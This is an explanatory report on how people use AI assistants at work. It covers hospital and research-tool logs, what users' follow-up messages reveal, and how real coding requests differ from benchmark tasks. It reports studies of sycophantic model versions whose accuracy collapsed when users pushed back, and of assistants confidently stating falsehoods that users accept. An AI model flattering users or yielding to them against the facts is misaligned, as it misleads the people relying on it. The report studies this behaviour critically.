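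MLCR-AA is the closest match to what Saint-Luc's staff do most, although its questions reflect the work of people who review insurance claims. Its detailed scores show that current models rarely contradict the record but often leave out something important, which fits the complaints from the pilot. The best model for accuracy scored 98.9 per cent, while the best for completeness scored 64.8 per cent.

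Even an index designed around real work may give such tasks little weight. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* bases its weights on the tasks that O\*NET lists for healthcare jobs, not on what people in those jobs ask AI to help with. Work with long records counts for 15 per cent and medical knowledge for 25 per cent.

The languages also differ. Saint-Luc's internal documents are mostly in French, but 93 per cent of the tasks in *InclusionMed*'s index are in English, and at most four are in French.

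CHI-Bench, a benchmark for administrative work with insurers, contains 75 American cases, including requests for an insurer to approve treatment in advance. The two best models in the November review completed only 25.3 per cent. But the benchmark requires models to complete the whole process, while Stanford's staff often wanted only the letter.

### Why rare tasks still need testing

A benchmark that copied the mix of tasks in the logs would be a poor safety test because it would include too few tasks where mistakes are dangerous. A random sample of 525 Stanford conversations would contain about 31 medical questions, and perhaps only one or two about a drug dose, where an error can kill a patient.

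Rare tasks also add up in a large hospital. If 5 per cent of Saint-Luc's conversations about clinical decisions contained a serious error, there would be about 82 errors in five months, or one every two days. Doctors would catch some, but with ratings on fewer than 1 per cent of answers, the hospital could easily miss a pattern.

Usage can also change quickly. Clinicians may avoid asking about treatment because they don't trust the answers, then ask more often once the models improve or colleagues recommend them. In the Stanford logs, people also asked clinical questions of a tool meant for other work. A hospital therefore needs to know how its assistant handles such questions before they become common.

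A benchmark full of hard cases poorly predicts how well an assistant handles ordinary work. Separate scores for common and dangerous tasks would be more useful than a single average. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks sixth of 22 models in *InclusionMed*'s overall index, but it scored 21.0 out of 100 on safety and ethics in HealthBench Professional, the lowest of the ten leading models.

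## Researchers using an AI literature assistant

The hospital logs contain little about what staff did with the answers. The Asta Interaction Dataset has more on this, because it records clicks as well as questions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, released the dataset in February 2026. It covers February to August 2025 and holds 258,935 queries and 432,059 interactions, such as opening a section of a report or following a link.

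Asta is a specialised tool for finding and summarising scientific papers, so its users' habits may not carry over to general-purpose assistants. The dataset covers only people who opted in to sharing their interactions for research (Ai2, *Frequently asked questions*), and people with confidential or unpublished ideas may have been less willing to do so. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), which announced the release, calls the users researchers, but the data don't include occupations, and some requests are clearly for student theses.

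Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, Ai2 published the text of the queries, after removing the under 1 per cent that a language model flagged as possibly containing personal information. Outsiders can therefore relabel the queries and check the results. However, the release has no user identifiers, so they cannot follow individuals, and none of its six files seems to cover clicks on cited excerpts. The findings below on return visits and experience therefore depend on the researchers' own analysis.

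### The two interfaces

PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers with brief AI-written comments, usually within 30 seconds. ScholarQA writes a report in several sections, which takes about two minutes. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, describe how it works:

1. The system searches Ai2's collection of papers and retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts.
2. A ranking model keeps the 50 most relevant.
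3. A language model extracts useful quotations, plans the sections and assigns quotations to them.
4. The model writes the report one section at a time, with citations.

In the tool's first nine weeks, reports averaged about 2,400 words. Each section starts collapsed, showing only its title, a short summary and the number of sources until the user clicks to open it. Clicking a citation opens a card with the paper's details and often the excerpt the model used. Clicking the title on the card opens the paper's page on Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine Asta is built on. When the search finds too little, the model writes from what it learned in training and cites "LLM Memory", so the user has no source to check.

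Queries to both tools were much longer than ordinary searches on Semantic Scholar:

| Average per query | PaperFinder | ScholarQA | Semantic Scholar search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17.04 | 36.96 | 5.35 |
| Named things or concepts | 4.00 | 5.14 | 2.25 |
| Explicit constraints, such as a range of years | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Ai2 describes ScholarQA queries as seven times longer than traditional searches. Traditional searches grew from 4.8 words in 2022 to more than 6 in 2025, so the ratio for 2025 alone would be closer to six. The average ScholarQA query was 37 words, but some users pasted in whole passages of their own drafts, which raises the average, so a typical query may be much shorter.

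Researchers also used general terms instead of specialist vocabulary for at least one concept in about 66 per cent of PaperFinder queries, compared with 38 per cent of ordinary searches. For example, someone who would once have typed "BERT fine-tuning instability" might now ask why some language models behave unpredictably when trained further.

### How much work users delegate

Ai2 concludes that people treat these tools as collaborative research partners, and some queries fit that description well. One user asked for help rewriting and restructuring the methodology section of a doctoral dissertation. Another pasted in part of a paper and wanted citations added from three software engineering publications. A third supplied a form with more than 15 fields to fill in about the heart drug sacubitril, and a fourth wanted a PhD proposal that would get past the plagiarism checker Turnitin.

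But such requests were a minority. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label a random sample of 30,000 queries, allowing more than one label per query. On ScholarQA, 6.2 per cent asked for a draft of an academic document, 5.2 per cent asked about gaps or limitations in existing research, and 1.1 per cent asked the tool to expand or rewrite text, while 51.6 per cent asked for an overview of a broad topic and 28.2 per cent asked for an explanation of a concept. On PaperFinder, 65.0 per cent of queries were about broad topics. Most people were using Asta for what Ai2 built it to do. These shares don't include any writing that the same people delegate to other assistants.

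Keyword queries also persisted, even among experienced users. One person's entire request to PaperFinder was "enzymatic electrolysis." Two words may be enough for someone who just wants a list of papers on a subject, so these queries don't necessarily reflect a failure to learn.

### Which parts of a report people open

Users skipped the introduction of ScholarQA reports 43 per cent of the time, and they opened the second section more often than any other. They opened some sections out of order in 52.4 per cent of reports. They most often moved on to the next section, but they also jumped ahead, went backwards and returned to the introduction from later sections. Some closed and reopened a section, probably to see its summary, which is visible only while the section is closed. The last section they opened was typically between the second and the fifth.

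Ai2 takes this as support for its collapsible design, but the design may have produced some of the behaviour. ScholarQA always begins with background, whether or not the user asked for it, and specialists have little reason to open an introduction to their own field. Users may also open a section without reading it, or find the answer in a two-line summary and never click.

### How often people check the sources

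Users clicked through to a cited paper from roughly 5 per cent of a sample of about 10,000 ScholarQA reports. The figure for PaperFinder was at least 15 per cent, as expected for a tool that mainly produces lists of papers. Users can also click a citation inside a ScholarQA report to see the supporting excerpt, and these clicks were 27 per cent more common on a user's fourth query than on their first. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10 per cent would rise to 12.7 per cent.

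The general public seems to check sources less often than Asta users do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI-written summary, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1 per cent of visits. The comparison is loose, because the Google study counted at most three sources per summary, while a ScholarQA report can cite dozens of papers to someone who was already looking for papers.

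The 5 per cent figure also doesn't show that users accepted the other 95 per cent of reports unchecked, since they may have found the excerpt on the citation card sufficient or checked somewhere else. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight academics who use AI in their writing. They distrusted AI-supplied references and relied heavily on checking them, for instance against the original PDFs. One described copying a title from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to make sure the paper existed. An assistant's click log would not record these checks, though eight interviews can't show how common they are.

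### Returning to old reports

About half of ScholarQA users went back to at least one earlier report. Far fewer submitted nearly the same query twice:

| | ScholarQA | PaperFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Users who revisited a report | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| Median time between visits | 3.8 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Revisits within an hour | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Revisits within a day | 72.2% | 71.2% |
| Users who submitted a near-duplicate query | 18.8% | 14.8% |
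| Median time between near-duplicates | 15.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

More than a quarter of revisits came over a day later. Ai2 infers that people keep the reports as reference material for continuing work. That is plausible for these later visits, but the timing alone doesn't show what people did when they came back. They might have copied a reference, opened a section they had skipped, or only reloaded an open tab. The researchers ignored returns within five minutes of the first visit, which rules out quick reloads but perhaps not people who requested a report and first read it an hour later.

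The 50.5 per cent is also a share of users rather than reports, and a user with many reports has more chances to revisit one. If each report had a 10 per cent chance of a second visit, someone with seven reports would have a 52 per cent chance of revisiting at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). Users could therefore have read most reports only once.

In *Information Re-Retrieval*, Teevan, Adar and colleagues studied a year of Yahoo's search logs and found that people often repeated searches, sometimes to find a page they had already seen. Asta saves its reports, so users can reopen one instead of searching again. That alone would probably make revisits more common than repeated queries.

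Users typically submitted near-duplicate queries to adjust the answer, for example by adding an instruction to answer in Chinese or to write in the future tense. ScholarQA did not accept follow-up questions during this period, so anyone who wanted a correction had to submit the whole question again.

### Link clicks as a measure of success

To judge which requests Asta handled well, the researchers used clicks on links to papers as a sign of success, because users rated fewer than 2 per cent of reports with a thumbs up or down. Clicks were much more common, and people who clicked a link were more likely to use Asta again than people who gave a thumbs up. The difference may be small, since the researchers also say, more cautiously, that clicks are at least as good an indicator of return as a thumbs up. Return visits are also an ambiguous sign of success, because keen users may click more and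 come back more whatever the quality of the reports.

As a second check, the researchers had a language model rate the quality of reports. Users clicked through to a paper from 5.5 per cent of the reports rated good and 3.9 per cent of those rated poor. The difference is statistically significant, but the correlation between rating and clicking was only 0.026.

The model was also a weak standard. Its judgements matched users' thumbs ratings on 102 of 138 reports, or 73.9 per cent. Users liked 100 of those reports, so approving every report would have produced 72.5 per cent agreement. The model identified 16 of the 38 reports that users disliked.

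If only reports with a click counted as successes, about 19 out of 20 of the reports that the model rated good would count as failures. Click rates might still be useful for comparing different kinds of request if a click means roughly the same thing in each, but research on search engines gives reasons to doubt that it does.

Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, had trained judges review Microsoft search sessions using video recordings of what users saw and did. The judges considered 6.5 per cent of queries with a click unsuccessful. They considered 53.2 per cent of queries without a click successful, often because the results page had already answered the question. In this sample, a missing click was therefore close to useless as a sign of failure. Difficult sessions were over-represented, so these rates are not typical.

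A click can also be a sign of doubt. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. Those who saw citations checked them for 193 of 1,976 answers, and they gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The experiment can't show whether people checked because they already doubted an answer or began to doubt it after checking, but in either case it would be a mistake to count these clicks as successes.

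Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, also note that when an AI summary appears above search results, a user who spends a long time on a linked page may be looking for something the summary left out, or the summary may have made them curious to read more. A simple rule based on clicks and reworded queries had a correlation of only 0.23 with the satisfaction users reported in a laboratory study, and 0.18 in a commercial search log. A language model that also considered the question, the summary and the text of the pages reached 0.41 and 0.46, which is still far from a reliable measure of any one person's satisfaction.

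Another reason for Asta's users to click was that they needed the paper. The researchers estimated how the odds of a click varied with the type of request, after allowing for each user's past habits. On PaperFinder, the odds were 17 per cent higher when someone wanted evidence for a claim and 53 per cent lower when someone wanted text generated or expanded. If a request would otherwise have a 15 per cent chance of a click, 53 per cent lower odds reduce that chance to about 8 per cent.

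The researchers interpret low odds of a click as a sign that Asta serves a kind of request badly. They are probably right about PaperFinder, which was never meant to write text. But the odds would also be low if the tool wrote well, because a person who asked for a better paragraph and got one has little reason to open a paper. The same problem applies to ScholarQA requests for a particular citation style, which had 38 per cent lower odds of a click. Many of those users wanted finished text with the references already in place.

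The researchers do not consistently treat clicks as a measure of success. Clicks on PaperFinder's links fell by 24 per cent between a user's first query and their fourth, which by that measure would mean the tool was getting worse for the people who kept using it. The researchers instead suggest that experienced users got what they needed from the list itself. That may well be true, but it could also explain why other requests got few clicks.

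### First, early and later queries

The researchers also compared what people asked for at three stages of experience:

| Share of queries | First query | Early queries | Later queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a broad topic | 61.2% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| Asking about causes or relationships | 15.8% | 16.0% | 17.1% |
| Finding a citation or evidence | 6.3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Specifying a research method | 41.8% | 45.5% | 47.2% |

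Queries became somewhat more specific, and most of the change came soon after the first query. The study followed the same users through all three stages, so the departure of less capable users can't explain the shift. This makes the evidence stronger than Anthropic's comparison, in which the newer and longer-standing Claude users were different people.

Users' queries may become more specific over time because their research projects do, so the change doesn't prove that they learned to use the tool better. A doctoral student might ask for an overview of soil bacteria in March and for evidence on one nitrogen-fixing species in June, and would have done the same with an ordinary search engine. The results also apply only to people who kept using the tool long enough to reach the later stage.

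The changes in clicking are harder to interpret. If the figure for first queries includes everyone and the figure for fourth queries includes only people who made at least four, departures could account for some of the 27 per cent rise in citation checking. Many people left early, especially those who ran into an error. Of first-time users whose query worked, 53 per cent came back, compared with 10 per cent of those who got an error.

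However, users leaving would not easily explain on its own why clicks moved in opposite directions on the two tools. If the people who stayed were those who click more, clicks should have risen on PaperFinder too. A better test of whether people learn to check sources would include only users who made at least four queries, and compare their first and fourth queries within the same kind of request.

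## How users judge and correct answers

A user's next message can reveal more about an answer than a click does. For example, someone who writes "no, I meant last year's figures" has said what went wrong. Most studies of these messages use WildChat, the public collection of conversations on which OpenAI tested its classifiers. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected the conversations by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to share their chats (*WildChat*, 2024).

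WildChat is a poor sample of how people use AI at work today. The original release covers April 2023 to May 2024, and 76 per cent of its conversations used GPT-3.5. It mixes work with private use and has no labels to separate them. A later version runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains large batches of near-identical prompts, apparently from automated programs. They also found that WildChat users behave more like Bing Copilot's most active users than its typical ones.

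### What the next message can mean

Users rarely rate an answer, but they often react to it in ways that hint at what they thought. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sorted these reactions into rephrasing, correction with or without a fix, requests for clarification, and praise. Added requirements and silence also matter, and every kind of reaction is ambiguous:

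| What the user does | Example | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the answer | "That's incorrect" | The user may be the one who is wrong |
| Rephrases the request | Asks for the same summary in different words | The answer may have been poor, or the original request unclear |
| Adds a requirement | "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" | The answer may have done everything the user first asked for |
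| Thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | The user may not have checked the answer |
| Sends nothing more | Leaves after reading a summary of a contract | The user may have got what they needed or given up |

The request to label an axis comes from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 165 of the 179 follow-up messages, or 92 per cent. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found far less feedback, with 17 per cent of the messages negative, 1 per cent positive and 82 per cent neutral.

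Part of the gap comes from the choice of conversations. Liu and colleagues read conversations with about five follow-ups each, while the average WildChat conversation has one or two, and people who keep going are often trying to fix something. Automatic labelling can also miss a lot of feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked in their WildChat conversations and a similar set from a site for comparing chatbots.

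Praise is rare in all of these studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting the assistant may get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings little benefit. Yet OpenAI's satisfaction classifier counted four times as many good interactions as bad ones on ChatGPT. Better models may explain some of the difference, but the classifier probably also counts many interactions without explicit praise as good.

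Users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and praise it when it complies with one it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found only about 572 such unjustified complaints when they built a training set of 186,000 examples, but these few cases had a large effect on a model they trained to score answers. The model preferred a proper refusal in 90 per cent of test cases when they corrected the labels, and in 29 per cent when they did not.

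### When the user does not complain

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model labelled 63 per cent of them as containing a failure. In 79 per cent of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed and without complaining. In another, "the confidence trap", the assistant confidently states something false and the user accepts it. If an assistant gives a manager the wrong notice period for a lease and the manager replies "great, now draft the letter", the conversation looks successful.

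The 79 per cent figure is partly a result of how invisible failures are defined. In 63 per cent of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among conversations with several messages, 50 per cent of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often people overlook or ignore a fault while they are still talking to the assistant.

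It is also hard to tell a walkaway from a user who left satisfied. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, their agreement on walkaways was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). It rose to 0.81 when both worked from the same list of signals that three models had found in each conversation, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Because both used the same list, the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean their labels were more accurate.

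Newer models fail much less often. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message WildChat prompts to four recent models, the failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so none could object. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people now notice a larger share of the mistakes.

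Interviews help explain why users stay silent. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spoke to 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used AI for complex tasks such as coding and research. When an answer was poor, participants often repeated the request, started a new chat or tried a different assistant. Several accepted a weak answer and fixed it by hand. One said, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting."

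A log would record most of these reactions as silence or as an unrelated new request. Some participants also found it hard to explain what was wrong, and some less experienced users did not know they could correct the assistant. The study cannot show how common each reaction is, but it gives good reason not to treat silence as approval.

### Whether models find the faults that users report

Developers would have little need for users' corrections if models could find every fault themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this with two kinds of faulty answer. For the controlled test, they took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant faults in them, producing 2,000 cases with one fault each. The model reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped one name for another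 or inverted a logical condition. In one case, removing a detail turned a command to delete inactive accounts into a command to delete every account.

They also collected 1,000 cases of real feedback from public conversation datasets. A model judged that the feedback in 48 per cent of cases would apply to anyone asking the same question, and they kept only those. The rest reflected what one user wanted, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and so was not evidence of a general fault in the answer.

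Two models then revised each answer, once with the feedback and once without it. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the revision had fixed the fault:

| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 49% | 81% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

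The paper's title overstates the result, since the larger model fixed most faults without any feedback. But users' comments clearly helped with the rest. Even just telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the success rate on planted faults by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

The researchers then asked the judge to compare the two revisions, without the user's comment, in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the fault. With real feedback, the judge chose the repaired answer in 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller model's. The remaining cases were not all preferences for the faulty answer, because the judge could also declare a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favoured improvements in style and overlooked corrections to the content.

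The results for real feedback are uncertain because the judge was unreliable at telling whether a revision had worked. Its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check of 63 real cases (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted faults), so some answers it counted as repaired may still have been wrong. With planted faults, the judge chose the repaired answer in 55 per cent of the larger model's cases and 81 per cent of the smaller model's. This is more reliable evidence that a judge can miss a real correction.

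This may also explain why Liu and colleagues had earlier concluded that users' feedback was too noisy to improve models reliably. In one of their comparisons, which used a scoring model, answers written with the feedback scored higher than new answers written without it only 19 per cent of the time. That rose to 48 per cent when the scoring model was given the user's complaint.

Anthropic and Microsoft also use models to judge success from transcripts. The transcripts include any complaint the user made, which should help the models detect faults. When the user doesn't complain, the models have to detect faults without that help, and they seem most likely to miss the ones that a similar model could not have fixed.

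### What users ask for after the first answer

Follow-up messages also show what people wanted but left out of their first request. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (July 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues extracted 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 WildChat conversations, about three per conversation. For example, a follow-up asking for a job advert to mention remote work and stay under 200 words counts as two expectations.

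Many of the expectations were that the answer be practical and follow the user's instructions. Six models answered the original requests, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met the expectations users later expressed. GPT-4o itself had the highest average score, 2.72. The models scored better on coherence and consistency than on being practical or following instructions.

These scores do not mean that the answers were mostly bad, because the expectations came from what users asked for after an earlier answer had failed to provide it. Anything that earlier answer got right did not count. The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-4o was the only large one.

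Another test measured how well the models could predict users' expectations from the first request alone. Even with ten guesses per request, the best model predicted only about 40 per cent of the expectations. Better models might do well at predicting unstated instructions that most people would want, such as including a deadline in a project plan. But some expectations probably did not exist when the user wrote the first message, so no model could reliably have predicted them. For example, a person may realise that a report needs a table only after seeing three pages of text.

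### Whether people change how they ask

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that users' habits change little over time, even after exchanges like these. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Bing Copilot users' messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex over six months, while the share of tasks that a model judged complete rose by at most 2 per cent. Light and heavy users differed by about ten times as much, and people who became heavy users had asked for different things from the start.

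*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. It separated the task from the wording around it, so "I want you to write" counted as wording and "a cover letter" as the task. Most users settled on a few phrasings within a handful of conversations, even though their tasks remained varied. Wording that a user tried early was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later.

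People who varied their wording more at first also kept using the service for longer. People with more uses for the tool may have had more reason to do both, so this doesn't show that experimenting made them stay. Users began to vary their wording again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's claim that experienced Claude users have developed better habits and strategies. Anthropic based that claim on a comparison of different people. Zhu and colleagues followed individuals, but identified them by internet address, which several people can share. They also examined only the opening message of each conversation, and someone could keep asking in the same way for years while becoming much better at spotting wrong answers.

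### Whether users question polished work

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks more directly at whether people check what they get. A classifier searched 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. About 12 per cent of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. (Anthropic used the word more broadly in its June report, where it included explanations and advice.)

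Users gave more direction when Claude was producing an artifact, but questioned the result less:

| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

People may question a polished document less because it looks finished. But Anthropic also points out that users may check work outside the chat, by testing code or showing a draft to a colleague, and that some artifacts contain few facts to check. A page layout, for example, has no figures to verify. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar tasks and find out what people did with the results.

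Conversations in which users refined an answer over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning as conversations without such refinement. This does not show that refining answers makes people more critical, because longer conversations also give users more opportunities to ask such questions. Anthropic's recommendation to treat the first answer as a starting point is still sensible.

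### Judgements at the time and later

People notice some faults only when they act on an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation straight away and again after a related event. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might get the second set of questions when a booking confirmation arrives.

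Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had a second rating. When trust changed, it usually fell, and participants explained that they had since checked other sources or reconsidered their options. This explanation is plausible, and a log of the original conversation would not record those later steps.

However, the statistical evidence is weak. The result for trust only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities that participants rated. If none of the six had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would pass the threshold (1 − 0.95⁶). The 71 pairs also came from only eight people, so one or two of them could have produced much of the pattern. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings, but establishing how often early ratings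 are too high would require a much larger study.

### Approval and accuracy

People may also like an assistant for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain used different standing instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two flattered the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions.

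On a benchmark of factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the most flattering version 8.7 per cent. The researchers then ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to one of the versions. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback.

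Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it less than the baseline. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the baseline. The final emails, graded by another model, did not differ significantly in quality between versions.

Naveed and Fain describe this as a gap between accuracy and approval. Their experiment shows that an assistant that holds its position under pressure can get worse ratings, even when people's work turns out no worse. It does not show that people preferred wrong answers to right ones, because the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion and help with emails. The instructions may also have made the objective version blunter than necessary, so a more tactful version might lose less approval.

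In a usage log, a specific complaint is much better evidence about correctness than satisfaction or silence. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and users complain about five of the wrong answers and two of the right ones. Then five of the seven answers that draw complaints are wrong (71 per cent). Of the 93 answers that draw no complaint, 15 are wrong (16 per cent), only slightly below the 20 per cent for all answers.

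Satisfaction is still useful for judging what the user can assess directly, such as the tone of an email, but much less useful for a legal reference or a calculation that the user cannot check. Comparing satisfaction before and after an update does not solve this problem, because complaints can fall when an assistant makes fewer mistakes or when it disagrees with users less. To tell which has happened, someone has to check a sample of the answers, including those that nobody complained about.

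## Real requests compared with benchmark tasks

Benchmark designers decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, so scoring does not depend on users noticing mistakes. They also tend to describe each task more fully than users do. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for programming in *RealSWE*, comparing 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

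Both benchmarks draw on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. A model gets one of these reports, called an issue, along with the program's code. It has to change the code, and automated tests check the result. The real requests come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Kim and colleagues used only the first request in each session, because SWE-bench gives a model only one. They also kept only requests to write new code or fix a fault.

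### What people leave out

The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the content of each request into categories based on GitHub's standard forms for reporting issues. The table shows the percentage of requests that contained each kind of information:

| Type of request | Information | What it covers | Real requests | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem statement | What goes wrong | 99.8 | 100.0 |
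| | Desired behaviour | What should happen instead | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| | Reproduction steps | How to make the fault appear | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| | Environment | Operating system and software versions | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| | Additional information | Anything else, such as links and dates | 26.9 | 47.8 |
| New feature | Problem statement | What to add or change | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| | Motivation | Why the user needs it | 8.9 | 96.1 |
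| | Additional information | Anything else | 29.6 | 53.4 |

The two least detailed kinds of request, a problem statement alone and a problem statement with some additional information, make up 88 per cent of the real requests and 7 per cent of the benchmark's.

Many of these real requests are probably underspecified, meaning they leave out information needed to judge what a good answer is. But a short request can be specific enough. For example, someone who reports a spelling mistake on a button doesn't need to give the correct spelling.

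The 88 per cent also describes only the requests that people typed. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 first requests and removed 871, mostly because a model or another tool had written them. The removed requests included 523 plans produced by Claude Code. When a developer works out a plan with the agent and then uses it to start a new session, the agent receives a much fuller request than the typed ones. If all 871 had been detailed, sparse requests would still make up about 40 per cent of the original set.

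Real requests differ from benchmark tasks less in length than in content. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the conventional benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. Many real requests may be only one line long, with a few long pasted error messages raising the average.

### One problem written in two ways

One SWE-bench task comes from an issue that williamdes (2020), in *glossary duplicate term with a different case*, reported to the developers of Sphinx, a program for producing documentation. Sphinx had begun to reject a glossary because it treated "MySQL" and "mysql" as the same term. The report contained all five kinds of information:

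- **Problem statement:** the text of the warning, with the file and line number
- **Desired behaviour:** a question asking whether the two spellings were different terms
- **Reproduction steps:** four commands that would produce the warning
- **Environment:** Unix, Python 3.6 and Sphinx 3.0.0
- **Additional information:** a note that the fault had appeared a few hours earlier

In the version that Kim and colleagues wrote to resemble a real request, the user says, "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing," and pastes the warning. A good programmer could probably guess the missing details. A model that only hid the warning would arguably have done what the user asked, but it would probably fail the tests because Sphinx would still store both terms in lower case.

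### How much the scores fall

Kim and colleagues prepared 381 SWE-bench tasks in this way, keeping the code and the tests the same. Seven models attempted each version three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved:

| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
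| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14 per cent of the original score. They fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features.

The researchers removed one kind of information at a time and retested four of the models to see which omissions mattered. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the score on bug fixes by 8.0 points on average, a statistically significant effect for all four models. Removing the reproduction steps, environment and additional information together lowered it by only 1.8 points. This may be because an agent can find the fault by running the program but can't learn what the user wants that way. For new features, leaving out the motivation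 lowered the score by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was significant for only one model.

The wording mattered much less. About 87 per cent of real requests were casual and 94 per cent of the benchmark's were formal, but rewriting a full request in casual language made no consistent difference. Anyone reporting a bug to an agent therefore gains more from saying what should happen instead than from polishing the report.

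Part of the fall may come from the tests. A user who leaves a detail open might accept several solutions, while the tests may accept only one. The experiment also did not let the models ask questions. It did not include leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might be better at inferring what users want. However, the stronger models in the experiment lost about the same share of their scores as the weaker ones.

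### Requests that depend on earlier messages

Outside programming, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, used logs to design a benchmark called WildToolBench. It tests whether an assistant calls the right tools, which are outside functions such as a weather service or a film database. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, identified three features of real use:

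- **Compositional tasks** combine several simple jobs in one message. For example, a user may ask for a list of popular films and a survey slide based on it. The assistant has to work out which steps depend on others and which can run at the same time.
- **Hidden intent** means that some of the necessary information is in an earlier message. After asking about the weather in Lyon, a user may write only "and on Sunday?"
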